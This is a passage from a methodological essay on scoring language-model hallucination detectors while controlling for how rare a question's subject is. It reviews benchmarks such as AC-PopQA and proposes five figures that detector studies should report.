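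The right score depends on how the detector will be used. If it is used to trigger lookups, it only has to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, whatever the reason, so a pooled score is suitable. The test questions should then resemble users' questions, with rare and common subjects in realistic proportions.

A reader deciding whether to believe a claim about a forgotten botanist can already see that the subject is obscure. A detector that flags every possible birthplace for the botanist doesn't help, so an adjusted score is more relevant. The reader should still take rarity into account. Suppose a detector unaffected by rarity, with an AUROC of 0.80, wrongly flags 28% of the right answers to the thousand questions and misses 28% of the wrong ones. Among the answers about rare subjects that it doesn't flag, only 40% are right.

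Even an adjusted AUROC measures how well a detector picks the wrong answer out of a pair, a task that nobody performs. Janes and colleagues prefer to fix the false-alarm rate at the same level in every group and report the share of cases detected.

### Existing benchmarks

Few benchmarks control for frequency when they score detectors, and none published so far seems to match right and wrong answers by frequency. The closest is AC-PopQA, from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from PopQA, and the researchers turned the answers into standalone claims. Detectors judged each claim without seeing the question or searching for evidence. The researchers reported AUROC separately for five groups of question subjects, sorted by page views.

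The probability of the claim's text and its perplexity both failed on the rarest group, and text probability improved as popularity rose. Asking the model to rate the claim compared best with the other methods on the rarest group. INTRA, which trains a small classifier on each of the model's middle layers and combines their results, performed best overall. Its lead was statistically significant in every group.

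INTRA must therefore use more than broad differences in popularity. It was trained on other PopQA claims. The researchers kept the test entities and question templates out of its training data, but the groups could still differ in ways that show in the claims' wording. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report how well popularity alone would do or how often each method flags true claims about rare subjects.

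Other benchmarks use popularity for different purposes. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links and other counts to estimate how hard its questions are, and it rates models, not detectors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) selected 90 entities from Chinese Wikipedia, split equally between obscure, moderately popular and popular ones, to find which types of entity lead to errors. Including equal numbers of rare and popular subjects doesn't stop rarity from predicting errors, because the model can still get more of the rare ones wrong. The first version of the thousand questions was also split equally, with 500 in each group.

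### What a detector study should report

Five numbers would show whether a detector's pooled score comes from rarity. The table gives them for two detectors on the thousand questions, each with a pooled AUROC of 0.80. One flags every rare question. The other is unaffected by rarity. Its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and it flags answers that score above the midpoint between the curves' averages.

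| Figure to report | Detector of rarity | Detector unaffected by rarity | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of frequency alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | Zhang and colleagues (phrase counts), Cheang and colleagues (page views) |
| AUROC among rare and common subjects | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.80 | Vazhentsev and colleagues |
| Share of rare truths flagged | 100% | 28% | New proposal |
| Share of common falsehoods missed | 100% | 28% | New proposal |
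| Gain in AUROC from adding the detector to frequency | 0 | 0.10 | Janes and colleagues, for medical tests; new proposal for frequency |

Requiring all five together is also a new proposal. Calculating the two error rates requires a threshold, which researchers should choose on separate data and use for both rare and common subjects. Otherwise, they could hide a high false-alarm rate on rare truths by adjusting the threshold for rare subjects.

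To calculate the gain, Janes and colleagues fit one model that predicts the outcome from the covariate alone and another that also uses the test result, then compare their AUROCs. Researchers should measure both AUROCs on questions that weren't used for fitting, because a model usually looks better on the data used to fit it. The second model's AUROC is misleading by itself. *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, a study of a tuberculosis test, points out that a combined score can perform well even when the test is poor, if the covariate is a good predictor. For example, combining frequency with random guesses would still give an AUROC of about 0.80.

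Subtracting the frequency baseline's AUROC from the detector's can understate what the detector adds, as it can with question-only baselines. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors with a baseline that sees only the text, and treats a difference of less than 0.05 as a sign that a high score may be an artefact. Applied to frequency, this rule would cast doubt on both detectors in the table, even though combining frequency with the detector unaffected by rarity raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90.

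Studies without frequency counts can apply the same method to a question-only baseline. Bulut argues that when there is one answer per question, measuring the gain over this baseline is the only way to show that a detector uses information from the answer itself. A length-only baseline takes almost no extra work to add.

These figures matter most when frequency predicts errors well. In Born and colleagues' medical coding task, frequency barely predicted invented codes. If better frequency counts confirmed this, adjusting for frequency would hardly change a detector's score on that task, and a high score would need some other explanation.
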